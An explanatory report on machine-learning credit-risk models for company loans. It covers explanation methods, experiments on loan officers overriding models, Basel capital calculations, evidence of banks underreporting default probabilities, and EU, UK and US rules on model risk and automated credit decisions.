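With real borrowers, nobody knows how much each input truly matters. In *Accuracy of explanations of machine learning models for credit decisions*, Alonso and Carbó (2022), working at the Bank of Spain, therefore created artificial loan applicants and set the importance of each input. They trained XGBoost and a neural network to predict default, then checked whether two explanation methods recovered the true ranking of the inputs. The methods were SHAP, averaged over all applicants, and permutation importance, which shuffles one input among the applicants and measures how much worse the predictions become.

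SHAP was generally more accurate, especially for XGBoost, but the accuracy of both methods varied considerably with the data and the model. The test may be too easy, because the artificial inputs were only weakly correlated, unlike most accounting ratios. It covered global importance, so it doesn't show how often SHAP would identify the right reasons for a particular firm's score. An explanation could also describe the model perfectly but still fail the test if the model had learned the wrong ranking. Alonso and Carbó tuned their models to predict well, which reduces this problem but cannot rule it out.

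*Unwrapping black box models* (Tejero, 2022), another Bank of Spain study, found explanation techniques useful for understanding a credit model, despite some limitations. This evidence supports using SHAP to look for faults, but it is much weaker support for treating one firm's SHAP values as the definitive reasons for a refusal.

### Models that need no separate explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that important decisions need models people can understand directly, because explanations added afterwards may be unreliable. Logistic regression is readable because each input's contribution to the log-odds is its weight multiplied by the difference between the firm's value and the comparison value, regardless of the order of the inputs. The single-split boosted trees described earlier are also readable, with or without monotonic constraints.

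Leaving out combinations of inputs may make a model less accurate, but the loss may be small. Maturo and colleagues cite a transparent boosting method for Italian companies that was competitive with opaque ones.

A readable model has some of the same weaknesses. Its weights on related ratios can shift when the lender retrains it, and they still measure correlation, not causation. Few officers could follow a readable model with 60 inputs, but everyone can see exactly how it calculated the PD. A lender should start with a readable model of perhaps ten inputs and replace it only if a complex one earns clearly more on held-back data.

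### Letting suppliers adjust the machine's credit limits

An officer who understands a PD may still disagree with it. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested whether lenders do better with more freedom to depart from a model. The lenders were 428 suppliers that sold goods on credit to almost 500,000 customers. The company Credit2B gave them a score and a recommended credit limit for each customer, based on a neural network that predicted late payment.

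On 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers received a slider that let them raise or lower each recommended limit. They were instructed to use it to apply their expertise and private information. Neither group knew about the experiment. Before the experiment, actual lending already differed from the recommended limit by about 51% on average, and the slider widened this gap by about 18 percentage points relative to the control group. Total credit did not change significantly. The suppliers made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases.

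Over the next two months, suppliers with the slider had a 13% larger reduction in late payment than the control group. They also sent fewer debts to collection agencies, and their customers' average credit score from another company rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100. The benefit was concentrated among unlisted customers with no social media accounts, presumably because the model had little data on them. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or for unlisted ones with social media accounts.

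The slider made late payment worse among customers that had many suppliers. Suppliers may have accepted more risk to win sales, since their orders grew by 68% more than the control group's. That figure is hard to reconcile with total credit, which did not change, and it relies partly on customers' own projections. The data also do not show which customers placed the extra orders.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that more discretion improved payment overall, but only in the short term and for trade credit, which carries no explicit interest. The outcome was mostly payment up to 30 days late, a much milder event than default. Credit2B did not save the slider movements, so the researchers inferred them from the amounts lent. They had not registered their analysis in advance, which makes the results for particular types of customer less certain. However, an automated search for the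 most responsive groups found similar customers. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

### Loan officers who overruled an AI model

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which fully automated decisions produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human decisions. People did about as well as the machines on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on complex or risky ones.

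*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied loan officers who made the final decision after seeing a model's recommendation. The data cover about 18,500 small-business loans that a Chinese lender approved in 2024. After a half-hour online meeting with the applicant, an officer could change the amount, interest rate or term, or approve a loan that the model would have refused. The researchers estimated how much more or less each loan earned than it would have on the model's terms.

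On average, the officers reduced profit by 0.5% of the amount lent. They improved it on 52% of loans, but their worst decisions were very costly. The results depended on the circumstances:

| Circumstance | Difference in the officer's contribution, % of amount lent |
|---|---|
| Officer noted support from the borrower's family | +0.86 |
| Officer noted an explanation for a lawsuit | +0.60 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same place | −1.05 |
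| Officer was behind colleagues in approvals | −0.70 |
| Borrower also had loans from other lenders | −1.39 |
| Decision in the half hour before dinner | −0.37 |

The dinner-time effect disappeared when the researchers tested all the factors together. In July 2024 the lender began to judge officers equally on the number of loans they approved and on how many defaulted. Afterwards, the officers' notes added more value and shared origins did less harm, but complicated applications did more harm. The study had no comparison group for this change, so other changes that year may have contributed.

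The average loss of 0.5% is a poor guide to whether officers should have the final say. The model would have refused 61% of these loans, so the alternative to the officers' terms was often no loan. For those loans, Chen and colleagues mostly compared the officers' terms with the rates the model suggested, which borrowers might not have accepted. They also had no data on applications that officers refused. The differences between circumstances are more informative because both sides of each comparison rest on the same assumptions.

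Explanations can also improve overrides. In an interview for Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), the researcher Tian Lu describes a field experiment that varied whether loan evaluators could see the main factors behind a recommendation. Seeing them hardly changed how often the evaluators disagreed with the model, but it made their corrections more accurate, especially when the factors seemed to contradict one another. Evaluators who saw the factors wrongly rejected fewer sound borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones, though too much disagreement with the model made decisions worse.

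### When to allow an override

An override is most likely to help when the officer has relevant information that the model lacks and that someone else can check, such as a new five-year sales contract, the loss of a major customer since the last accounts, or an error in the data. It is likely to do harm when the officer is a friend of the borrower, needs one more approval to meet a target, or marks the firm down again for debt that the PD already reflects.

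Good information may still be too weak to change the decision. Suppose past borrowers with a confirmed long-term contract had half the odds of default that the model predicted. If the refused firm has such a contract, its odds fall from 0.135 to 0.068 and its PD from 11.9% to 6.3%, still almost twice the cut-off. A bank can set a standard adjustment like this for each common reason for an override, so that its size doesn't depend on the officer's enthusiasm. If a reason keeps proving useful, the bank should add it to the model as an input.

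For each override, the bank should record the original PD, the officer's PD, the reason, the evidence, the date and the people responsible. It must do this before the outcome is known. It can then compare both sets of PDs with actual defaults among the same firms. Suppose officers cut the average PD of 400 firms from 4% to 2%, and 14 of them default within a year:

| | Expected defaults | Actual defaults |
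|---|---|---|
| Model | 16 | 14 |
| Officers | 8 | 14 |

If the officers were right and defaults were independent, 14 or more would occur only about 3% of the time. The model's estimate fits the result much better. The bank should make this comparison separately for each override reason and across several years. An officer with 20 such overrides would see less than one default a year on average, which is too few to judge that officer's decisions.

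The comparison doesn't work for firms that the model would have accepted but an officer refused, because the bank never sees whether they would have repaid. A bank could allow overrides on a randomly chosen half of borderline applications and follow the model on the rest. Comparing the profits of the two halves, including the income lost through refusals, would directly measure the value of the officers' discretion. Costello and colleagues showed that lenders can run such a test during ordinary business.

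### Doubts about human review in 2026

Banks often present human review as a safeguard against a model's mistakes, but in 2026 officials began to question how far banks could rely on it. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that having a person check every action of an autonomous AI agent was "unlikely to be realistic". Seers (2026) reported for Reuters that the speech might mark a shift, since the Bank had long insisted that its existing rules were sufficient. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, considered overall accountability more important than human review.

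Breeden was talking about agents that trade or make payments, but trade credit has the same problem of volume. The average supplier in the Credit2B experiment had more than 7,000 customers and received new recommendations every month. Spending half an hour on each customer would take 3,500 hours a month, the work of about 22 full-time staff. Members of the Bank of England's industry group debated whether human review was enough, and one suggested that errors might become so hard to detect that firms would need to monitor the parts of a system in real time.

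Review is much more affordable for large company loans, since a day's work on the example firm's loan costs little compared with a possible loss of 4.5 million. But the reviewer may still miss a mistake, because someone who sees hundreds of correct PDs may stop looking closely. A bank can test this by planting a few files with known errors, such as an interest expense with a misplaced decimal point, and counting how many its reviewers catch.

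## Meeting bank supervisors' requirements

A bank that calculates its required capital from its own PDs benefits when they are low, because lower PDs reduce the requirement. Supervisors therefore keep checking an internal model after they have approved it. They usually give banks more freedom with models that only help to approve or price loans.

### Capital for the example loan

The Basel formula applies the one-factor model to a year so bad that only one in 1,000 would be worse:

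bad-year default rate = N[(N⁻¹(PD) + √ρ × 3.09) ÷ √(1 − ρ)]

capital = LGD × (bad-year default rate − PD) × maturity adjustment × amount owed

The formula subtracts the PD because provisions and the interest margin should already cover the expected loss. The bank cannot choose the asset correlation, which falls from 0.24 for the safest companies towards 0.12 for the riskiest:

ρ = 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD)

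The maturity adjustment increases capital for longer loans, since a borrower can weaken this year and default later. For a loan with M years to run, it is

[1 + (M − 2.5) × b] ÷ (1 − 1.5 × b), where b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

The table shows the formula's results for the example firm's loan of 10 million, with an LGD of 45% and the standard maturity of 2.5 years. The lower correlation for smaller companies doesn't apply because the firm's sales of 110 million are too high.

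| | PD of 1% | PD of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Asset correlation | 0.193 | 0.164 |
| Bad-year default rate | 14.0% | 19.0% |
| Loss beyond expected loss, share of loan | 5.86% | 7.66% |
| Maturity adjustment | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| Capital, share of loan | 7.39% | 9.19% |
| Capital | 739,000 | 919,000 |

Doubling the PD doubles the expected loss but raises required capital by only 24%, or 180,000. Even so, a bank with 10 billion of such loans that reported a PD of 1% when the true figure was 2% would need 180 million less capital than it should. It could use that 180 million to support another 2.4 billion of loans with a reported PD of 1%. Supervisors also require buffers above this minimum, so the actual saving would be larger.

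### The PD floor and the output floor

Two floors limit how much capital a bank can save. Under the final Basel III rules, the PD for a corporate loan cannot be below 0.05%, however safe the borrower looks. At that PD, the bank must hold 157,000 of capital against the example loan, compared with 116,000 at the earlier floor of 0.03%.

The output floor requires a bank's total risk-weighted exposure to be at least 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give. The EU is phasing the floor in, from 50% in 2025 to 72.5% in 2030. The standardised approach usually gives a company without an external rating a risk weight of 100%, which means capital of 800,000 on the example loan. If a bank made only loans like this one, the full floor would be 580,000 per loan, and lowering a PD below about 0.55% would no longer reduce the capital it needs.

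Neither floor would reveal the false PD of 1%, because the resulting 739,000 is above both. Supervisors have to find such errors by examining the model.

### Evidence that banks report low PDs

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation*, used German loan records to study what happened when banks began to base capital requirements on their own models. The banks systematically underreported risk, and those with more to gain did so more. In the 2016 version of the paper, reported PDs were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. At that rate, a firm with a true PD of 2% would have a reported PD of 1% to 1.5%.

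An unexpected recession could also leave PDs below default rates, but it would affect all loans. *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, which examines the same German reform, reports no such error in the PDs of loans that stayed under the traditional approach. Banks also charged higher interest on loans made under the model-based approach, which suggests they recognised a risk missing from their reported PDs.

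Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared the PDs that US banks gave the same company when they had lent to it through a syndicated loan, which several lenders share. Differences between these PDs cannot come from differences between borrowers. Banks with less capital reported lower risk, especially on large, risky loans and on borrowers that outsiders find hard to assess. The pattern remained after controlling for permanent differences between banks, so consistent optimism at some banks cannot alone explain it. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in loan prices. In the 2014 version, Plosser and Santos found portfolio-level differences in PD of up to 1 percentage point.

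*Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) also used syndicated loans. It found that the PDs of nine large US banks differed substantially, but only a few banks were biased, setting PDs systematically high or low. A supervisor therefore needs to compare banks individually, because raising every bank's PDs by the same amount would not correct the problem.

### The EBA's comparison of June 2026

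European supervisors make such comparisons every year. The latest results, published by the EBA (2026), cover 99 banks and mostly use data from December 2024. Supervisors judged almost half of the estimates they assessed to be adequate. In several portfolios they found 10–13% of estimates unjustifiably low, but they rarely found more than 5% unjustifiably high. The imbalance may arise because banks prefer low estimates, but supervisors may also look harder for underestimates because EU law requires them to correct these in particular.

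Banks' PDs have become more alike. The range containing nearly all banks' average corporate PDs narrowed from 3.5 percentage points in 2015 to 2.5 in 2025, although the middle half of banks stayed about as far apart as before. The EBA suggests that the work of regulators and supervisors may explain the general narrowing.

On average, PDs were higher than the default rates of the previous ten years in every type of lending. This result and the German evidence, which seem to conflict, cover different periods and rules. The ten years exclude the 2008–09 financial crisis and include the pandemic, when public support kept defaults low. Banks also add margins of conservatism to their PDs. An average PD above the recent default rate is therefore normal, and individual banks can still report PDs that are too low.

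The EBA also compared the PDs that banks use for capital with those they use for IFRS 9 provisions. Among banks that estimate their own LGDs, the median ratio of provision PD to capital PD was 81% for corporate borrowers other than small and medium-sized ones. Provision PDs have no margin or floor, so a ratio below 100% is unsurprising. At a quarter of the banks, however, the provision PD was at least 12% higher than the capital PD. This may be because provision PDs react more to current economic conditions, but a supervisor can reasonably ask such a bank to show that this is the reason.

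### Machine learning in the ECB's guide

The ECB added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models in July 2025, after banks had asked for clarification. The June 2026 edition keeps that section and removes only material on estimating how much borrowers will draw from their credit lines. The guide only explains how the ECB interprets existing law, but a bank needs the ECB's permission to use an internal model and so has good reason to follow it.

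The section covers models that are hard to explain because they have many parameters and highly non-linear relationships, such as random forests, boosted trees and neural networks. Logistic regression does not count as machine learning here. Single-split boosted trees, which are easier to interpret, are a borderline case that a bank should discuss with its supervisor before building one.

A bank has to show that a complex model performs well enough to justify its complexity, but the ECB sets no minimum improvement. Better decisions can count as performance, as well as better statistics, so a bank could estimate how much money a higher AUC would save, as in the earlier comparison of a small and a large bank. Each input needs an economic rationale, and a model with many inputs needs more justification. The bank should ask staff who know the borrowers whether the chosen inputs make sense.

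Overfitting matters to supervisors partly because it can lower a bank's required capital even when the average PD is right. Suppose two firms both have a true PD of 2%, but an overfitted model gives one a PD of 1% and the other 3%. With loans of 10 million each, the required capital is 739,000 for the first and 1,027,000 for the second. The average is 883,000, compared with 919,000 at the true PD, so the bank holds about 4% less capital for the same risk. If the PDs really were 1% and 3%, the lower capital would be legitimate. Only tests on other data can distinguish the two cases. The ECB warns banks about using the same records to train a ranking model and then to set the PDs of its grades, because safe-looking firms may get PDs that are too low and risky-looking ones PDs that are too high.

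When the link between inputs and PDs is hard to see, the bank needs tools that give both global and local explanations, as SHAP can. The bank must document each tool's weaknesses, and its validators should check at least once a year whether the tool is still suitable. One way to check would be to run the tool on artificial borrowers with known risk factors, as the Bank of Spain researchers did.

Another person must be able to reproduce the training. Random forests depend on random numbers, so the bank has to store the seeds, the starting values from which the computer generates those numbers. For some methods it also has to store the order of the training records, since a different order can produce a different model. The validators should also examine how much the PDs change with other seeds and settings, because a reproducible result can still be unstable.

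The ECB allows models that update themselves if the bank justifies using one and prevents it from putting material changes into effect automatically. The bank also has to watch for small changes that add up. If a model lowered its PDs by 2% every month, each update would look minor, but after a year the PDs would be 22% lower. A PD that started at 2% would have fallen to 1.57%.

Staff should override a model's inputs or final rating only in exceptional cases. The ECB treats very frequent or poorly justified overrides of a machine-learning model as a strong sign that the model's design may be wrong or too complex. Before overriding a rating, staff should use the explanation tools to understand what produced it. For models with many inputs, they should also record which information the model lacked and why it matters. The bank then measures whether overrides improve the ratings.

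The ECB generally treats a bank's first move from a traditional model to one based mostly on machine learning as a material change, which requires permission beforehand. The bank should normally start using the model within three months of getting permission. Board members, senior managers, auditors and the staff who use the ratings need to know enough about machine learning for their own roles. For a very complex or self-updating model, the internal auditors should normally plan a detailed review every year.

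### The US guidance of April 2026

US regulators have moved towards fewer detailed expectations. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model risk. The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, covers models for any important purpose, including loan approval and pricing, whereas the ECB's section covers only models used for capital.

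SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. The 2011 definition did not include the word "complex". A boosted model of default clearly meets the new definition, but a rule that refuses any company with liabilities above 80% of assets does not if someone chose the 80% limit by judgment. The Z-score is harder to classify, because an analyst can calculate it in a spreadsheet but Altman found its weights by a statistical method.

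Validation has three parts: examining whether the model's design makes sense, comparing its outputs with what later happened (outcomes analysis), and monitoring it as borrowers and markets change. For a default model, outcomes analysis means comparing PDs with defaults, as in the back-tests described earlier. If the differences exceed limits the bank has set, it may have to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. When there is little theory by which to judge a model's design, validators can instead use measures of interpretability or compare the model with others.

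Banks normally validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent need can start earlier if it limits the model's use or monitors it more closely. The Federal Reserve does not specify how often later validation should happen. It also gives more weight to the quality of the review than to the reviewers' place in the organisation, while the ECB expects large banks to keep developers and validators in separate units under different senior managers.

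The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models. The guidance is not binding on banks of any size, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it. The agencies can still act if poor control of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

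The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because the agencies consider both new and quickly changing. It therefore covers a boosted tree but not a chatbot that reads a company's accounts and produces a PD. If a lender feeds a chatbot's rating of an annual report into a logistic regression, the guidance covers only the regression, although an error in the rating would affect the PD. The bank has to decide for itself how to control the chatbot, and it would be sensible to test the whole system as one model.

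In the OCC bulletin that accompanied the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The bulletin also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance for examiners on credit scoring models.

### How the UK rules compare

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its principles for managing model risk in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. The statement applies to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements, but it covers all their models, including those used only for lending. Each bank must make a named senior manager responsible for model risk. The regulator also expects banks to consider similar controls for complex rule-based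 methods that affect important decisions. The US definition of a model leaves out these methods.

| | ECB guide, machine-learning section | US guidance, SR 26-2 | UK statement, SS1/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those used for required capital | Complex models for any purpose, except generative and agentic AI | Models for any purpose |
| Banks concerned | Those the ECB supervises directly | Mostly those with over $30 billion in assets | Those with approved internal models |
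| Timing of validation | Before use, then at least yearly | Usually before use, then as the model requires | Before use, then according to the model's risk |

A bank active in all three places could prepare one set of evidence to the ECB's standard and use most of it in the other two. It would still have to add evidence on its lending-only models for the UK and decide how to control generative AI in the United States.

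### Whether the rules hold back better models

Strict approval can delay useful models. EU banks had until January 2022 to bring most internal models into line with newer rules on estimating default probabilities. According to the EBA, some models were still waiting for changes or approval in September 2025, and work on some portfolios would not finish until 2026. A bank that submits a boosted model may therefore wait while its training data become outdated.

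The delay can affect lending as well as capital. Under EU rules, a bank should use its capital model when it makes credit decisions, and under the ECB's guide it must explain why if it doesn't use a machine-learning model for some of those decisions. If approval takes two years, the bank may miss out on the reduction in losses that the Bank of Italy's researchers expected from machine learning. Alternatively, it may run separate models for lending and capital and have to justify the difference.

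Unclear rules can discourage banks too. The EBA's *Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2023), a report on a consultation about banks' internal models ("internal ratings-based", or IRB, in the rules), lists overfitting, staff skills, explainability and the classification of model changes as the main complications. The ECB's section addresses all four, but a bank still cannot know in advance how much extra accuracy will justify a complex model, and two supervisory teams could decide this differently.

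Supervisors have good reasons for caution, because PDs that are half what they should be usually pass a one-year back-test. Flexible models also give their builders more settings to choose from. Suppose 18 versions of a boosted model rank firms equally well, but their capital requirements vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3%. A bank that picked the version with the lowest requirement would cut its requirement by about 5%. Each version's settings might look reasonable on their own, so a validator would need to see all 18 results to notice that the bank had picked the lowest.

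Behn and colleagues conclude that sophisticated rules can have unwanted effects when strategic behaviour is hard to detect. They studied conventional models that German banks adopted when the rules changed, so banning machine learning would not have prevented the problem. Their evidence supports checking the level of every bank's PDs more than placing special limits on particular algorithms.

The ECB's requirements to store random seeds and record overrides take little effort to meet and make manipulation easier to detect. Its requirement to justify complexity is more likely to keep a good model out of use, especially at a small bank that sees too few defaults to prove an improvement. The US guidance avoids that problem, but it is too recent for anyone to judge from defaults whether banks' errors have grown. For now, a cautious bank can use logistic regression to calculate its capital requirements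 and run a machine-learning model beside it. If the second model regularly predicts defaults that the first one misses, the bank will have the evidence it needs to apply for a change.

### What a validator should find in the file

The ECB expects a qualified outsider to be able to understand and rebuild an internal model from its documents. The Federal Reserve asks for less detail, but its guidance also relies on good records and an inventory of models. For a machine-learning model of company default, the file should contain the following:

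| Part of the file | Contents |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The decisions the model supports, and the borrowers it should not score |
| Data | Sources, the definition of default, the date when each figure became available, excluded records, and checks that analysts label unlikely payers consistently |
| Choice of model | Results for every version tried, including a logistic regression on the same data, and the reason for each input |
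| Training record | Code and software versions, settings, random seeds, and the order of the records |
| Tests | Results on later years, the number of defaults in each test, and default rates by grade compared with PDs before and after margins |
| Effect on capital | The change from the previous model, separating a lower average PD from a wider spread of PDs |
| Explanations | The method, its comparison group, its known weaknesses, and the latest yearly check |
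| Use | Overrides and their results, monitoring reports, and triggers for recalibration or withdrawal |
| Changes | Each version, who approved it, and the combined effect of all small changes since the last approval |
| Outside suppliers | What the supplier has not disclosed, and the bank's own tests on its borrowers |
| Weaknesses | Unsolved problems, who must fix them, and by when |

Developers often delete the results for rejected versions of a model. Without these results, a validator cannot tell whether the bank chose the most accurate version or the one that required it to hold the least capital.

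The bank can test the file by asking an employee who did not help build the model to retrain it from the file. The employee should get exactly the same PD for the example firm. If the bank reported 2.0% and the employee gets 1.9%, the records are incomplete or the model in use is not the one the file describes.

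## Following the law on automated credit decisions about companies

Supervisors check a bank's models to keep the bank safe, and a refused borrower can rarely use the supervisors' rules to challenge a decision. The laws that give borrowers rights mostly protect individuals rather than companies. In the EU, a sole trader, who runs a business without forming a company, has several claims against an automated refusal, while a limited company has few. US law also covers companies, but a larger firm has to know to ask for the reasons for a refusal.

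### The AI Act's credit category

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on suppliers and users of "high-risk" AI systems. One high-risk category covers systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness or establish the credit score of "natural persons", meaning people rather than companies. Suppliers of these systems will have to control the quality of the training data, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Someone seriously affected by a decision based on the system's output will be able to ask the lender for an explanation, even if an employee made the final decision.

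The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards are late. Only one standard had appeared by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's researchers keep up to date.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out which credit models the category would include:

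| Purpose of the system | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Scoring companies only, from their accounts | No |
| Checking an owner who backs a company's loan | No |
| Scoring sole traders from business data only | No |
| Scoring sole traders from their personal finances | Yes |
| Scoring both companies and individuals | Yes |
| Only calculating a bank's required capital | No |
| Only monitoring loans already granted | No |

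A lender cannot avoid the category by having an employee approve each decision. The draft excludes owners who guarantee a loan because the company is the main beneficiary of the credit. That reasoning is questionable because the lender may assess the owner's finances much as it would for a mortgage, and the owner could lose a home if the company fails. Sole traders will also be hard to classify because their businesses are not legally separate from them, so the business accounts show the owner's income and debts.

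These classifications could still change. The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to a software vendor's guide, Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). The guidelines will not be binding, but the authorities that enforce the Act are likely to use them as a starting point.

The draft gives lenders a reason to keep separate models for sole traders and companies. A combined model has more defaults to learn from, but the whole model would have to meet the high-risk standard. Systems in use before December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly. A lender might therefore put off rebuilding a model that has drifted, leaving borrowers with worse decisions and fewer rights.

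### When data protection law reaches the owner

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, but only to data about people. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A lender may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or a law with suitable safeguards allows it. In the first two cases, the person can demand that a human step in and can contest the decision.

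The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), widened this right in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its clients made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumers with low scores. Under SCHUFA's interpretation, nobody would have had to give her an explanation, because the bureau had not made the decision and the lender did not know the method.

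A lender can check whether it draws strongly on a score by counting how many applicants below a certain score it refuses. If it refuses 97 of every 100, it probably does, but if its officers read the files and approve 40 of every 100, it probably doesn't.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) set out what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that she was entitled to know which of her personal data the credit agency had used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to follow it. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, and a lender can work this out by rerunning its model, as described earlier. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit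 assessment* (2025), a company that claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets must show them to the court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the applicant may see.

A limited company cannot use these rulings for its own score, but its owner sometimes can. For example, a lender might buy the owner's personal credit score and refuse nearly every company whose owner scores badly. The score is personal data and the lender draws strongly on it, but the owner would still have to show that the refusal significantly affects them personally. That seems plausible if the company is their only source of income, and much less so if they own a tenth of the shares. In the SCHUFA case the applicant and the person scored were the same, so the ruling does not settle this.

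The GDPR also seems to cover more credit scoring of sole traders than the draft AI Act guidelines do. Their business figures are information about an identifiable person, so a score based only on those figures can fall under Article 22 without being high-risk under the AI Act.

### What a European bank owes a company

Companies have one right of their own in the EU. Article 431 of the Capital Requirements Regulation, which otherwise deals with what banks publish about their risks, requires a bank to explain its rating decision, on request, to a company that has applied for a loan. The explanation must be in writing if the company wants it, at a cost in proportion to the loan. The right is easy to overlook, and a 2017 post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs pointed out that an agreement on feedback for small firms whose applications banks had rejected did not mention it.

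French law goes further than the EU rule. Under *Article L313-12-1 of the French Monetary and Financial Code*, a company that has or applies for a loan can ask for its rating as well as the factors behind it. Neither rule gives the company a right to human review, and the EU rule does not bind lenders outside banking regulation, such as many online platforms.

The EBA's 2020 guidelines on loan origination cover lending to companies as well as to consumers. A bank that uses automated models should understand their data, assumptions and limits, have procedures to detect and prevent bias, test the results regularly and let staff override them. A company that is refused a loan cannot enforce these guidelines, but the bank's supervisor can ask for evidence that the bank follows them. AFME, a banking trade body, predicted in its response, *EBA consultation on draft guidelines on loan origination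 and monitoring*, that banks would have to redevelop their systems significantly to document and explain practices they mostly followed already.

### Notice and reasons in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, religion, age and several other characteristics. It covers business credit, and for a company it protects against discrimination based on the people behind it. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues under the Act, also requires lenders to tell applicants about a refusal. The duties depend on the firm's revenue in the previous financial year:

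| Applicant | Notice of refusal | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of $1 million or less | Within 30 days of a completed application | With the refusal, or on request after the lender has told the firm of this right |
| Revenue above $1 million | Within a reasonable time | In writing, if the firm asks in writing within 60 days |

Suppliers that sell on credit have only the lighter duties, even when the customer is small. A lender may discard its records on a larger firm 60 days after refusing it credit, unless the firm has asked for the reasons or asked the lender to keep the records. A firm that waits longer may therefore lose both its right to the reasons and the records it could have used as evidence.

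The reasons must be specific. "Liabilities too high relative to assets" may be enough if it is true, but "your score was too low" is not. This is awkward for lenders whose main reason changes when they retrain the model, as in the earlier example with two debt ratios. In circulars from 2022 and 2023, the CFPB warned that using a complex algorithm does not excuse vague reasons, and that lenders cannot comply by ticking the nearest box on a sample form if it differs from the real reason. The CFPB withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, but lenders' duty to give specific reasons comes from Regulation B, not from guidance.

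### The end of the effects test, and less data

A lender can disadvantage a group without intending to. Suppose it requires three years of accounts and approves 60% of firms owned by men but only 42% of firms owned by women, because more of the women's firms are new. Under the effects test, also called disparate impact, the requirement could be illegal unless the lender shows that it serves a real business need that no fairer rule would meet as well.

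The CFPB has removed this test from Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. Deliberate discrimination remains illegal, including when a lender chooses a neutral-looking rule in order to discriminate. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may disagree with the CFPB's reading of the Act. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), from the consumer-law group NCLC, argues that the rule destroys fair-lending enforcement. A lender would be wise to keep measuring approval ratios, because a court, a state or a later administration could bring the test back while today's loans are still outstanding.

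The change matters particularly for machine learning, because the builder of a boosted tree may not know that a combination of industry, postcode and firm age stands in for the owner's ethnicity. Without an effects test, a refused firm has to prove that the discrimination was intended, when it may not have been.

The CFPB has also cut back a rule that makes lenders report on small-business applications. The rule's aim is to address the funding gaps of small firms and those owned by women or minorities, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule* explains. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements* (2026) sets out the main changes:

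| | 2023 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders that must report | At least 100 small-business loans a year | At least 1,000 |
| Firms that count as small | Revenue up to $5 million | Up to $1 million |
| Merchant cash advances and farm loans | Included | Excluded |

A merchant cash advance is money up front in exchange for a share of future sales. Lenders must comply with the rule from 1 January 2028, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Finalizes Slimmed-Down Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule* (2026). The CFPB argued that lower reporting costs would prevent cuts in lending. The NCRC (2026), a group that campaigns for fair access to credit, replies that the costs were already small and the savings even smaller. If so, reducing the reporting requirements loses useful evidence for little benefit. A lender that makes 600 small-business loans a year would have had to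 report under the 2023 version but no longer has to, so outsiders won't be able to compare its refusals by type of owner.

### Evidence on unequal treatment

Lenders treated small firms unequally long before they automated their decisions. *Discrimination in the Small-Business Credit Market* (Blanchflower, Levine and Zimmerman, 2003) used US surveys of small firms from 1993 and 1998. It found that lenders were about twice as likely to refuse Black-owned firms as white-owned ones, even after controlling for creditworthiness and other differences. Lenders may have had information that the surveys missed, but it would have to be important to explain a gap that large. In the Chinese study described earlier, loan officers did worse on loans to borrowers from their home area, which suggests another kind of favouritism.

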